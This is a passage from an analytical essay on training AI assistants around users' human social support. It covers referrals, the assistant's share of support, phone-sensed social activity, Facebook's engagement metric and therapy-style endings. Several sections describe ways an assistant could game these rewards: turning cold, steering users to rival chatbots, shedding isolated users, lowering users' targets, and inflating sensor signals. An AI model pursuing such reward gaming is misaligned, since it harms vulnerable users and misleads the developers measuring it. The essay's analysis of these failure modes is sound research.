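This doesn't establish that recommending friends works. A chatbot is more likely to mention friends to someone who has already talked about them, and such people may be more willing to seek help of any kind. The result for professional help is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 1.86, and 71.3% of the participants were already in therapy or on medication, so many had little to gain from being told to seek professional help. Still, the findings count against rewarding chatbots for making suggestions, because the suggestion they made most reliably had no visible effect on what users did.

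In the same survey, most participants had professional care, and 45% still used AI for emotional support often or very often. Human help may therefore not end dependence. The worried user could see a therapist weekly and still ask the assistant about her emails every night.

### What referral costs the user

One respondent in a study by Ajmani and colleagues got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a clinician said that a bare crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them", and users found generic recommendations dismissive or impossible to act on. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt scripted message can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person with no support at all. This evidence is mostly testimony and argument. It makes the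 harm credible but doesn't show how many users leave, which a company would want to know before changing its training.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025) warns that referring someone to a helpline that is closed, or that the model has made up, can deepen their distress. Even a correct referral may be useless. Among the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 30.7% had turned to AI partly because they couldn't afford professional help, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One person caring for a husband with Alzheimer's worried that nobody would look after him during a hospital stay.

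Friends and relatives aren't always available or safe. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had no support except a boyfriend, who was the problem. Another was LGBTQ+, hadn't told friends or family, and lived among hostile people. More often, users have someone to talk to but hold back. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry others, at 62.4%, while 40.1% had nobody they trusted to talk to. An interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) thought that friends and family "get fatigued" by constant complaints. Telling such a person to call a friend doesn't remove this worry, so the assistant would have to help them see that the friend might not mind.

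Unneeded referrals also make it harder for other patients to get care. Patient experts told NICE that Talking Therapies services already struggle to meet demand. If a clinic in the invented example had 50 places and filled them at random from those who made contact, all 36 people who needed care would get in under policy A, but only about five of the ten who needed it would under policy B.

### Handing over to a person

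One way to address these problems is the warm handover, in which the assistant stays with the user until a person takes over. Some services added a "direct booking" feature to Limbic that does part of this by letting patients choose an assessment slot before they leave the chat. For people who aren't ready for a handover, Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", in which the assistant helps the user name someone who might be supportive, work out what to say and practise saying it. This takes more turns than giving out a phone number, so a penalty on long conversations would discourage it.

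In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a more direct way to connect users with human help. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no chat details.

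The feature lets users choose a safe person in advance, while they are calm, and human review should catch many false alarms. It doesn't cover the worried user, who has never mentioned self-harm. A notification also doesn't count as a contact, because OpenAI can see that the message was sent but not whether a phone call followed. If the company judged the feature by enrolments or messages sent, it could report success even if nobody had called.

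Many of the people handover is meant to help don't want it. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six responses to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Immediate connection to a human came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred handover or crisis resources to continued conversation, but those with two or more signs of high risk barely did. An assistant trained on the ratings of average users would therefore hand over more readily than the people at greatest risk would like. Those people may be wrong about what is good for them, as clinical guidelines would imply, but handover doesn't protect them if they close the app to avoid it.

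### Rewarding only needed contacts

The other reply is to reward only contacts that a clinician judges to have been needed. A company could test this without collecting health records. It could give policy A to 1,000 users and policy B to another 1,000, attach a different referral code to each policy, and have clinics report how many people arrived with each code and how many of them needed to come. In the invented example, these totals would be 41 and 36 under A, and 100 and 10 under B. The totals would be enough to choose between two versions of an assistant, but not to reward individual replies. Occasionally assessing users who weren't referred would show how many people in need each version missed.

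Rewarding the assistant this way works only for help that leaves a record. If a worried user calls her sister, no clinic will report the call, and the sister never agreed to report anything to an AI company. The assistant could ask the user a month later, but she might say yes to please it or to stop the questions. If training counts only recorded contacts, it will push the assistant towards recommending clinics over relatives, even to users who mainly need to talk to a relative.

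## Penalising the assistant's share of a user's social support

A measure of support that didn't rely on clinic records could also include the sister. If A is the support a user gets from the assistant and H is the support she gets from people, the assistant's share of her social support is A/(A+H). A developer could subtract a multiple of this share from the reward, so that training favours an assistant whose users get most of their support from people.

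Penalising the assistant's share of a user's social support is only a proposal, and no published system appears to use it in training. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani et al., 2026) states that evidence on the long-term effects of AI "has yet to be systematically translated" into training objectives. The nearest idea is in *Relationship-Centered Care* (Shivam et al., 2026), which proposes that mental-health systems treat more frequent and better supportive contact with people as their primary behavioural outcome. One of its examples is a feature that helps the user draft a message to someone she trusts.

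### The arithmetic of the share

Suppose that one unit of support is one occasion in a week on which the worried user talks a problem through.

| Situation | A | H | Support share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| She uses the assistant more and talks to people as often as before | 6 | 8 | 0.43 |
| She loses half of her human support | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| She has nobody to talk to | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
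| She has nobody, and the assistant halves its support | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row the share more than doubles, although the assistant has displaced nobody. In the third row she has lost four conversations a week with people, which is surely worse, but the share is lower than in the second. A penalty on the share would therefore penalise the harmless change more than the harmful one.

When H is zero, the share is 1 for any positive A, so halving A doesn't lower it. The assistant can lower the share on its own only by withdrawing completely. Even then, the formula gives 0/0, which the developer would have to define as zero.

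Penalising the share would mostly teach the assistant to do less for users who already have plenty of support. At the starting point, dropping one of the assistant's two conversations lowers the share by 0.09, while adding one conversation with a person lowers it by only 0.02. Dropping a conversation is also much easier than adding one with a person.

The incentive is better for users who rely mainly on the assistant. If A is 6 and H is 2, adding a conversation with a person lowers the share about twice as much as dropping one with the assistant. For the user with nobody, one conversation with a person would cut the share from 1.00 to 0.67. This is the best argument for using the share as a target, but it depends on the user having someone to talk to and the assistant finding out that they talked.

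### Penalising falls in human support

A developer who cares about displacement could instead penalise falls in H. The assistant would then receive no penalty for the user in the second row or for someone who had nobody to begin with. It would receive a penalty of four units for the user in the third row.

But her human support might have fallen because her sister moved abroad. To hold the assistant responsible, the developer needs to estimate what H would have been without it, as with referrals. Random assignment can provide this estimate for a group. If H falls from 8 to 5 among people given the assistant and from 8 to 6 among people who go without, the assistant accounts for one of the three lost units. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made this kind of comparison and found no significant overall effect on people's social health.

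Without random assignment, it is easy to mistake an effect of loneliness for its cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Those who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. It did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, and the analyses were exploratory, so the direction of cause remains uncertain. If people often turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, penalising the assistant's share of their social support would penalise it for loneliness it didn't cause.

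### How social scientists measure support

Social scientists often map a person's support with a name generator, a question in which they ask her to list the people who play a certain part in her life. For example, they commonly ask with whom she has discussed important matters in the past six months. They then ask how close she is to each person and how often the two talk. This gives a detailed picture, but it takes time and relies on her memory.

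The short Lubben Social Network Scale is quicker. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* lists its six questions, three about relatives and the same three about friends. Respondents say how many they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they feel at ease talking to about private matters. Each answer scores from 0 for "none" to 5 for "nine or more", so the total ranges from 0 to 30. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, a score below 12 indicates isolation because it means the respondent has, on average, fewer than two people for each kind of contact.

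Both instruments mainly count people, so neither directly gives the assistant's share of a user's support. An assistant would add one entry to the count however much the user talked to it. If she had eight confidants and one assistant, the assistant's share would be 0.11 whether she opened the app once a month or every hour. To measure the amount of support, the developer needs to ask how often she received it.

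Received support, however, differs from perceived support, which is a person's sense that help would be available if she needed it. *The associations of use of social network sites with perceived social support* cites a correlation of only 0.35 between the two, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. It also cites several studies in which perceived support better predicted psychological adjustment. The worried user may be certain that her sister would come at once, but have no reason to call her in a good month. If she still chats to the assistant about small things, the assistant's share of her received support is 1.00 that month, although she has lost nothing that matters to her.

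### What an assistant could infer from conversations

A company can estimate its own A fairly well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. Language models summarised the sessions and sorted them by purpose, and human annotators agreed with the sorting 93% of the time on average. The estimate still depends on what the company counts as support. In the survey, 11.8% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of those who shared their chats had at least one session that the models classed as companionship.

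The company also sees only how people use its own product. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed American adults who use AI for social or personal purposes, a broad category that includes amusing themselves, and found that 47% regularly used two or more chatbots.

H is much harder to estimate, because the only evidence is what users mention. Someone who only asks for code may have a dozen close friends and never mention any of them. When users do mention people, language models identify the names well but interpret the relationships less reliably, as *LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) points out. Six mentions of Anna could refer to a supportive friend or to a colleague who bullies the user.

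*Why Are We Lonely?* (Kim, Paek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 read Reddit posts and judged 15 statements adapted from a loneliness questionnaire, such as that the writer is unhappy doing so many things alone. The model matched a human annotator on 76% of judgements for posts by people caring for a relative or friend, and on 80% for other posts. But where the annotator saw evidence against a statement, the model agreed 63% of the time for carers' posts and 47% for the others. The test used only 60 posts, all chosen because they seemed lonely. If the same weakness carried over to chats, the assistant would tend to overlook signs that a user has company, and so overstate its own share of the user's social support.

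Longer histories don't necessarily solve the problem. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict from ChatGPT conversations which of 766 people had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, the best model would rank the pair correctly about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34% had the symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and it missed about half of the cases. The study didn't try to predict social support, but there is no obvious reason why that would be easier to infer, since a user's friends may never come up in the chats. A developer would also want to know whether people used ChatGPT instead of human support or alongside it, which Sehgal and colleagues say their data cannot show.

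Asking users directly would be more accurate, at least while nothing depends on the answer.

### Who turns to chatbots for company

In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The assistant's average share of social support across all users is therefore probably low, even if a small group depends on chatbots for almost all of its support.

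Zhang and colleagues measured network size with the two Lubben questions about private matters. People with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main use of chatbots, and were more willing to confide in them. The link with companionship was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship.

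People with larger social networks reported higher well-being, as in most earlier research. At a given intensity of use, people who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on the average of six well-being questions. The survey was taken at one time, so the researchers could not tell whether these people were already unhappier before they started. The researchers also checked whether companionship made up for a small network. They found no sign that it did, and their statistical tests favoured no meaningful effect.

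The same survey found a weaker link between network size and well-being among intensive users, which the researchers took as a hint that heavy use erodes the benefits of human company. But the same coefficient also means that intensive use was associated with higher well-being, especially among people with small networks. The difference was about 0.36 points for someone whose network size was one standard deviation below average, and about 0.14 for people with large networks. This could also mean that chatbots helped isolated people most. The survey data don't show which reading is right, and the case for penalising the assistant's share assumes the first.

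For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives a tiny effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not observe anyone's H falling.

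Time spent with a companion chatbot is a weak predictor of loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, found a correlation of only 0.10 between session length and loneliness among 404 regular users. The size of users' social networks helped explain loneliness, as did neuroticism and problematic use.

### Lowering the share without helping the user

The easiest way for an assistant to lower the share is to be cold. If it gives short, flat answers to personal questions, users will confide in it less, and the share will fall even if they confide in nobody else. It could also change the subject whenever a conversation becomes intimate. In the chats Zhang and colleagues collected for their 2025 study, 18% of high-disclosure conversations involved suicidal thoughts. Of the people Elon University surveyed, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people,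 so users would probably tell nobody some of what the assistant discouraged them from sharing.

An LLM judge might not catch a cold reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a grading prompt that flags an assistant for presenting itself as a replacement for people or endorsing a lonely user's withdrawal from them, and a cold reply does neither. The prompt also exempts conversations in which the user asked for an AI companion or best friend, and the assistant's share of those users' social support may be among the highest.

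If the company infers H from conversations, the assistant can raise it by getting users to mention more friends. Even a kind question like "Who did you see this weekend?" could have this effect, because the answer would count as human support even if the friend had given none. The assistant could also lower its measured share by suggesting that the user take her worries to another chatbot. If she moved four of her six weekly conversations to a rival app, the share would drop from 0.43 to 0.20, but she would still rely on AI just as much.

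A company can lower the assistant's average share of users' social support by avoiding isolated users. Suppose that the share is 0.20 for 90 users and 1.00 for ten who have nobody else. The average is 0.28. If the ten leave, it falls to 0.20, but the remaining users are no better off. The company could discourage isolated users without refusing them, for example by restricting use at night and calling this a sleep measure. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, people with more depressive symptoms, who also talked more about loneliness, held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others.

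### Users with few people to turn to

Such a penalty would most harm people who can't easily replace the assistant with a person. One respondent who relied on AI for social needs told Elon University, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions". Stigma can also isolate people. Non-binary people in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey were more likely than others to use chatbots mainly for companionship, possibly because they had less support offline. Carers' friends may stop visiting. In 17 of the 29 carers' posts that Kim and colleagues examined closely, the annotator attributed the loneliness at least partly to the carer feeling abandoned by people they already knew.

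Without the assistant, these users may have no one to talk to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a study reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a human texting partner eased loneliness more than a chatbot did, but the participants were first-year students. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, noted that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people. Shivam et al. concede that their own proposal could cause harm by steering someone away from the only support available.

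The penalty could vary with how much human support a user has. Liu and colleagues provide some grounds for this, because they found seven types of AI companion user, some of whom gained social confidence while others risked further isolation. The developer could multiply the assistant's share by a weight of H/8, capped at 1, where H is the user's units of human support. The penalty would then be zero for a user with no human support and reach its full size at eight units.

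This version is seriously flawed in that the assistant would score better after displacing almost everyone the user knew. If A is 6 and H is 8, the penalty is 0.43. If the user then drifts away from her friends until H is 1, the assistant's share rises to 0.86, but the weight falls to 0.125 and the penalty to 0.11.

Fixing the weight when she signs up would remove that incentive. Two Lubben questions would be enough to set it roughly, and the penalty in this example would then rise to 0.86. But if her husband died a year later, the assistant would be penalised for supporting her through it. To revise the weight fairly, the company would have to know whether she had lost people because of the assistant or for some other reason. The penalty on falls in H needs the same counterfactual. The company would also have to record which users have nobody to turn to, and those users may not want it to.

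## Using offline social activity as the reward

Data from a user's phone could give a developer a better estimate of her human support than her chats do, because she carries the phone when she visits her sister. The developer could then reward the assistant for increases in the time its users spend with other people, instead of penalising it for the share of their support it provides. If the worried user spent three hours with friends and family last week and five this week, the reward would be two.

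Nobody appears to have trained an assistant this way, so the evidence on the proposal is indirect. Researchers have used phones to detect loneliness and sociability, two trials have measured the social lives of people assigned to use chatbots, and Facebook once optimised its news feed for a similar goal.

### What a phone can record

Suppose the worried user has dinner at her sister's. Each source of data could register the visit, and each could get it wrong.

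| Source | Evidence of the visit | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | She reports it | She forgets, or her mood colours the answer |
| Calendar | An entry for dinner | She cancelled, or never writes family visits down |
| Location | Two hours at her sister's address | Her sister was out |
| Bluetooth | Her sister's phone in range | They sat in separate rooms |
| Call and message logs | A call to say she is on her way | The logs miss calls made in other apps |
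| Sampled audio | Voices near her phone | The voices came from the television |

Questionnaires are cheap, but *Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices* points out that people struggle to report accurately on a period as long as two weeks, and that their current mood affects their answers. Sensors avoid these problems but can't measure how people feel about the company they keep. The review *Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults* therefore still describes self-reports as essential.

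### How accurately phones detect loneliness and sociability

In the most detailed test, Doryab, Villalba and colleagues (2019, *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*) followed 160 first-year students at an American university for a 16-week semester. They collected data on location, nearby Bluetooth devices, calls, texts and screen use, along with inferences from audio, and gave each student a wristband to record steps and sleep. They used this data to try to predict which students would score as lonely on a questionnaire at the end of the semester. Their best model was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 57% to 59% for calling every student lonely.

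That 80.2% accuracy is probably optimistic, because the researchers extracted 77,805 features from the data of fewer than 140 students per sensor, tried 120 combinations of sensors and reported the best. Using all the sensors gave 74.1%. Bluetooth alone, which might seem the most direct evidence of company, gave 55.6%, slightly less than labelling every student lonely would have.

A reward would depend on detecting change. The study reports 88.4% accuracy at sorting students into those who became lonelier, became less lonely or stayed the same, compared with 69.3% for always guessing "the same". But it also reports that only 13 of the 160 students crossed the line between low and high loneliness, which would make that guess right 92% of the time. The 69.3% and 92% figures are hard to reconcile, so the result is weak support for using phones to track change.

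Studies of sociability are larger, and their results are more modest. *Sensing Sociability* (Harari, Müller and colleagues, 2019) used an app on the phones of 709 young adults to classify sounds from the microphone as conversation or not. Participants were around conversation for an average of 146 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 109 minutes between people. This time had a correlation of only 0.18 with self-reported extraversion, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation. The measurements could still be accurate, since a shy student may share a noisy flat and an outgoing one may work alone.

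More kinds of data help. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, used 30 days of records from 624 volunteers, including calls, app use, music and movement. They predicted sociableness better than any other trait they tested, with a correlation of 0.40, which explains about 16% of the variation. But sociableness is fairly stable, so a model that can tell a sociable person from a solitary one may still be unable to tell whether the solitary person had a better week than usual.

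Movement can also be a misleading sign of social connection. *Unmasking Nuances Affecting Loneliness* found that students who lacked close relationships moved around more and visited more places than students who lacked a social circle. A reward for going out would treat the first group as better off, although both groups were lonely.

### The privacy cost

Participants in Doryab and colleagues' study agreed to all this and knew its purpose. Users of a commercial assistant may understand less of what they accept. Stachl and colleagues warn that people are often unaware of what their phones share and struggle with permission systems, and that some apps bypass those systems. An assistant company would add a record of where its users go and whom they meet to a record of their worries, and most users probably wouldn't want any company to hold all of that.

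The people around the user have no say in whether data about them is collected. To identify calls to close contacts, Doryab and colleagues asked students for the phone numbers of family and friends. Their app also logged the addresses of nearby Bluetooth devices and sorted them by how often they appeared, to separate roommates and partners from strangers. If ChatGPT collected similar data, its records could include a user's sister who came to dinner, even if she had never used ChatGPT.

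The research platform in *A Digital Phenotypic Assessment in Neuro-Oncology (DANO)* helps protect privacy by storing a scrambled code in place of each phone number, along with the time and length of each call. Anyone with the data can still see, for example, that a user called the same person every Sunday and that the calls stopped in March. The phone could protect privacy better by adding up the week's social time itself and sending the company only the total, but the company would then have little way of checking it.

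Existing research offers few good examples of how to protect privacy or test models on new groups of people. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used phones or wearables to monitor diagnosed mental disorders. Only six of the studies addressed anonymisation, and only one tested its model on an outside group of people.

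### Two trials of chatbot use and social life

A developer would want to know that assistants affect users' social lives before using offline social activity as a reward. The largest trial to examine this, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 completed the study.

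The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or anything they liked. They didn't assign how long participants used the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

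The table shows the main results for the engaging voice and time spent, in points on each scale. Socialising was measured with the short Lubben scale.

| Outcome | Scale | Engaging voice compared with text | Each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
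| Problematic use | 1–5 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The last column contains the trial's best-known finding, that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. This is only a correlation. Someone whose friends were away that month may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The comparison with text uses random assignment, but it could still be biased because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the voice affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

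The type of conversation also made a small difference. At the same amount of use, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) but less dependent (by 0.06) than those who talked about anything they liked. So training a model to reduce loneliness might steer conversations in the opposite direction from training it to reduce dependence.

Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether the chatbot or the season was responsible. Fang and colleagues also had a language model label ChatGPT's messages. About 15% of the text version's messages suggested a social activity, more than in either voice version, but the people assigned to text did not report more socialising.

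*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, however, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its results make a large effect over three weeks unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

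The groups did differ on one measure, which was how much they wanted company. The Replika group scored higher than the word-game group after one week and again after two. After the first week, the averages were 1.95 and 1.46 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was gone. The questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score could mean a healthy desire for company or an unmet need for it. A developer who used this scale as a reward would not know which one the assistant was producing.

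Neither trial tested an assistant trained to get people to spend time together. A later trial didn't either. It used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, to vary how relationship-seeking the model was.

### Why one user's week is a poor reward

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, one standard deviation more use was associated with a socialising score 0.05 points lower. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.92 at the start, so the difference is about 0.05 standard deviations. If a better assistant could increase its users' socialising by 0.05 standard deviations, that would be about five and a half more minutes of conversation a day, based on Harari and colleagues' data.

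An improvement this small might well be worth having across a billion users, but it is almost impossible to detect in any one of them. If a developer compared a random user of the better assistant with a random user of the old one, the first would have the more sociable week about 51.4% of the time. A sister's birthday or a bad cold would affect how much someone socialized that week far more than anything the assistant wrote.

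To detect such an effect, the developer has to average over many people. The usual formula for the number needed in each of two groups is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With δ at 0.05, n is about 6,270. If people dropped out as often as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the developer would have to enrol about 16,200 in each group.

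Measuring everyone's social activity beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because the analysis can then adjust for some of the stable differences between them. Harari and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.54 between people's conversation habits at two times four weeks apart. At that correlation, each group would need about 4,440 people. Poor measurement increases the number. If the phone's estimate had a correlation of 0.4 with people's actual social activity, an effect of 0.05 would shrink to 0.02 in the data, and each group would need about 39,200 people.

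OpenAI could find that many volunteers for a month-long comparison of two versions of ChatGPT. But training adjusts a model after every batch of replies, and each comparison would provide only one piece of information. The worried user's location data also wouldn't show which of the week's replies led her to visit her sister.

The developer might try to get around this by training a model to predict next week's social activity from this week's chats, then using its predictions to score each reply. Such a model would mostly learn that people who talk about parties go to parties, so an assistant trained on its scores would learn to bring up parties, whether or not that led users to socialize more.

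### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook has already tried to optimise a product for social connection. In January 2018 it announced that it would change how News Feed ranked posts to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation", in the words of Mosseri, then head of News Feed (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, 2018). The company called its measure "meaningful social interactions".

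The company took some care over the measure. According to the American broadcaster KVIA, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that who was involved mattered more than the type of interaction. The ranking nevertheless needed numbers that a computer could collect for every post. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* gives the weights:

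- a like: 1 point
- a reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation: 5 points
- a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP: 30 points

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people were connected, such as being friends or members of the same group. The weights did not depend on whether people were being pleasant to each other. Before the multipliers, four significant comments in a quarrel earned 120 points, more than a hundred likes on a photo of a new baby would earn.

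BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook about a post headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents that the post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble getting its pieces on self-care and animals seen. If all of the post's comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes.

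Facebook's own researchers saw the problem too. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that interactions rose after the change, but that data scientists wrote in a memo of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news. Others warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Earlier, in 2017, Facebook had begun counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, and *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that its researchers were quick to suspect a flaw. Nieman Lab (2021) summarises an outside report from 2019, which found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

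Facebook publicly defended the change as good for its users. Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018) reported that time spent fell by roughly 5%. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he expected people to interact more over time and Facebook to become more successful as a result. So a large company was willing to give up some use for a social goal, at least while it expected to get that use back. The change failed mainly because its measure rewarded any interaction that provoked a response.

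### How an assistant could raise the figure

Time spent with people offline is a better training target than comments, because people are less likely to meet in person purely out of anger. But a phone records only signs that people are together, and training would favour whatever produced those signs most easily.

Doryab and colleagues counted a student as socialising after 20 minutes in a residential building or green space if the phone picked up voices or noise for at least 80% of the time. A student alone in a dormitory with the television on could meet this definition. Bluetooth has the same weakness, because it detects a stranger's phone on a train as readily as a friend's phone at home. An assistant rewarded for either signal could score well by suggesting that users work alone in a busy café.

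If the reward counted calls or messages, the assistant could increase it by suggesting that the user send "thinking of you" to ten people every morning. The user's sister might like the first message, but by the third week she would probably have stopped answering. Counting only replies or long calls would make the reward harder to game, but would also penalise a user whose friends are busy.

More serious harm could come from the people a user spends time with. The reward counts an hour with a controlling partner the same as an hour with a good friend. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had no support except the boyfriend who was the problem, and the reward would favour advising her to stay in with him. The developer could let users exclude people from the count, but a user in her position may not want to put her boyfriend's name on a list he could find on her phone.

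As with the support share, the company could also raise its average by losing isolated users. If its users averaged 146 minutes of conversation a day, the quietest tenth might average only 30. Losing that tenth would raise the overall average by about 13 minutes, more than twice the better assistant's gain in the earlier example. To prevent this, the company would have to assign users to versions at random and keep counting everyone it assigned, including those who leave. It would need their permission to keep tracking them after they stopped using the product.

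### Introverts and targets that users set

Such a reward would also encourage the assistant to pressure people who like being alone. If an introvert is happy with one long dinner a week, the assistant could still earn more reward by getting him to go out on the other six evenings. It would gain more from nagging him than from helping someone who already goes out every night, and he might reasonably switch to another assistant.

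The best answer is to let users set their own targets. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, a plan for a randomised trial, describes a similar approach, in which a chatbot coaches people towards a personality change they have chosen. Every evening the chatbot asks whether they had an opportunity to do what they had planned, and whether they managed it. Asking about opportunity distinguishes a user who avoided her friends from one whose friends were all away. The researchers intended to use phone sensing only as additional evidence of change.

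For an assistant, the reward could be H/T, capped at 1, where H is the number of hours a user spends with people in a week and T is the number she wants. If she wants four hours, three would give a reward of 0.75, and four or more would give 1. The introvert could set T at two, and the assistant would get no extra reward for hours beyond that. Data from individual weeks would be as noisy as before, so the company would still have to compare averages across large groups.

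The easiest way for an assistant to raise H/T is to lower T, the user's target. If it talked the worried user down from four hours to one, it could earn the full reward without her seeing anyone more often, and she might welcome the advice as realistic. Kirk and colleagues describe this problem, in which the relationship changes the goals that are supposed to guide it. The company could reduce the risk by asking for her target on a separate form before she starts using the assistant, and again every few months. But a depressed user who has stopped expecting anything from other people may set a low target without any persuasion, and the assistant would then earn the full reward without helping her see people more often.

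## Counting a user's departure as success: endings in therapy and coaching

Psychotherapists and coaches also work towards goals their clients have set, and they usually expect to stop once the client meets them. A developer could reward an assistant for the same result, called graduation, when a user plans to stop using it or use it less because she has met her goal. If the worried user wanted to send her emails without checking them first, and three months later she did, the developer would reward the assistant when she stopped writing to it.

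The trouble is that a user who no longer needs the assistant and a user who found it useless leave identical usage data.

### How therapists and coaches plan an ending

In short-term therapy, the therapist usually raises the ending in the first few sessions. She and the client agree on goals, such as taking the bus alone again, and the client regularly fills in a short questionnaire so that both can see whether things are improving. At a review they decide whether to continue, try something else or stop. As the client improves, they may meet less often, every two weeks and then every month, so that he can practise coping alone while still having someone to report to. Near the end they write a relapse plan listing the situations likely to bring the problem back, the early signs and what helped last time. He can return if he needs to.

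Coaches do much the same without a diagnosis. A coach and client typically agree on a goal and a number of sessions, then use the last one to review what has changed and what the client will do next. No standard questionnaire covers a goal like speaking up in meetings, but goal attainment scaling, which Kiresuk and Sherman devised for mental health services in 1968, can turn almost any goal into a number. Before the work starts, the client and coach describe five possible results, with 0 for the one they expect. The worried user's scale might look like this:

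| Score | Of her last ten work emails, how many she checked with any AI |
|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or 10, as now |
| −1 | 4 to 8 |
| 0 | 2 or 3 |
| +1 | 1 |
| +2 | None |

If she has several goals, each with a score x and a weight w for its importance, a standard formula combines them:

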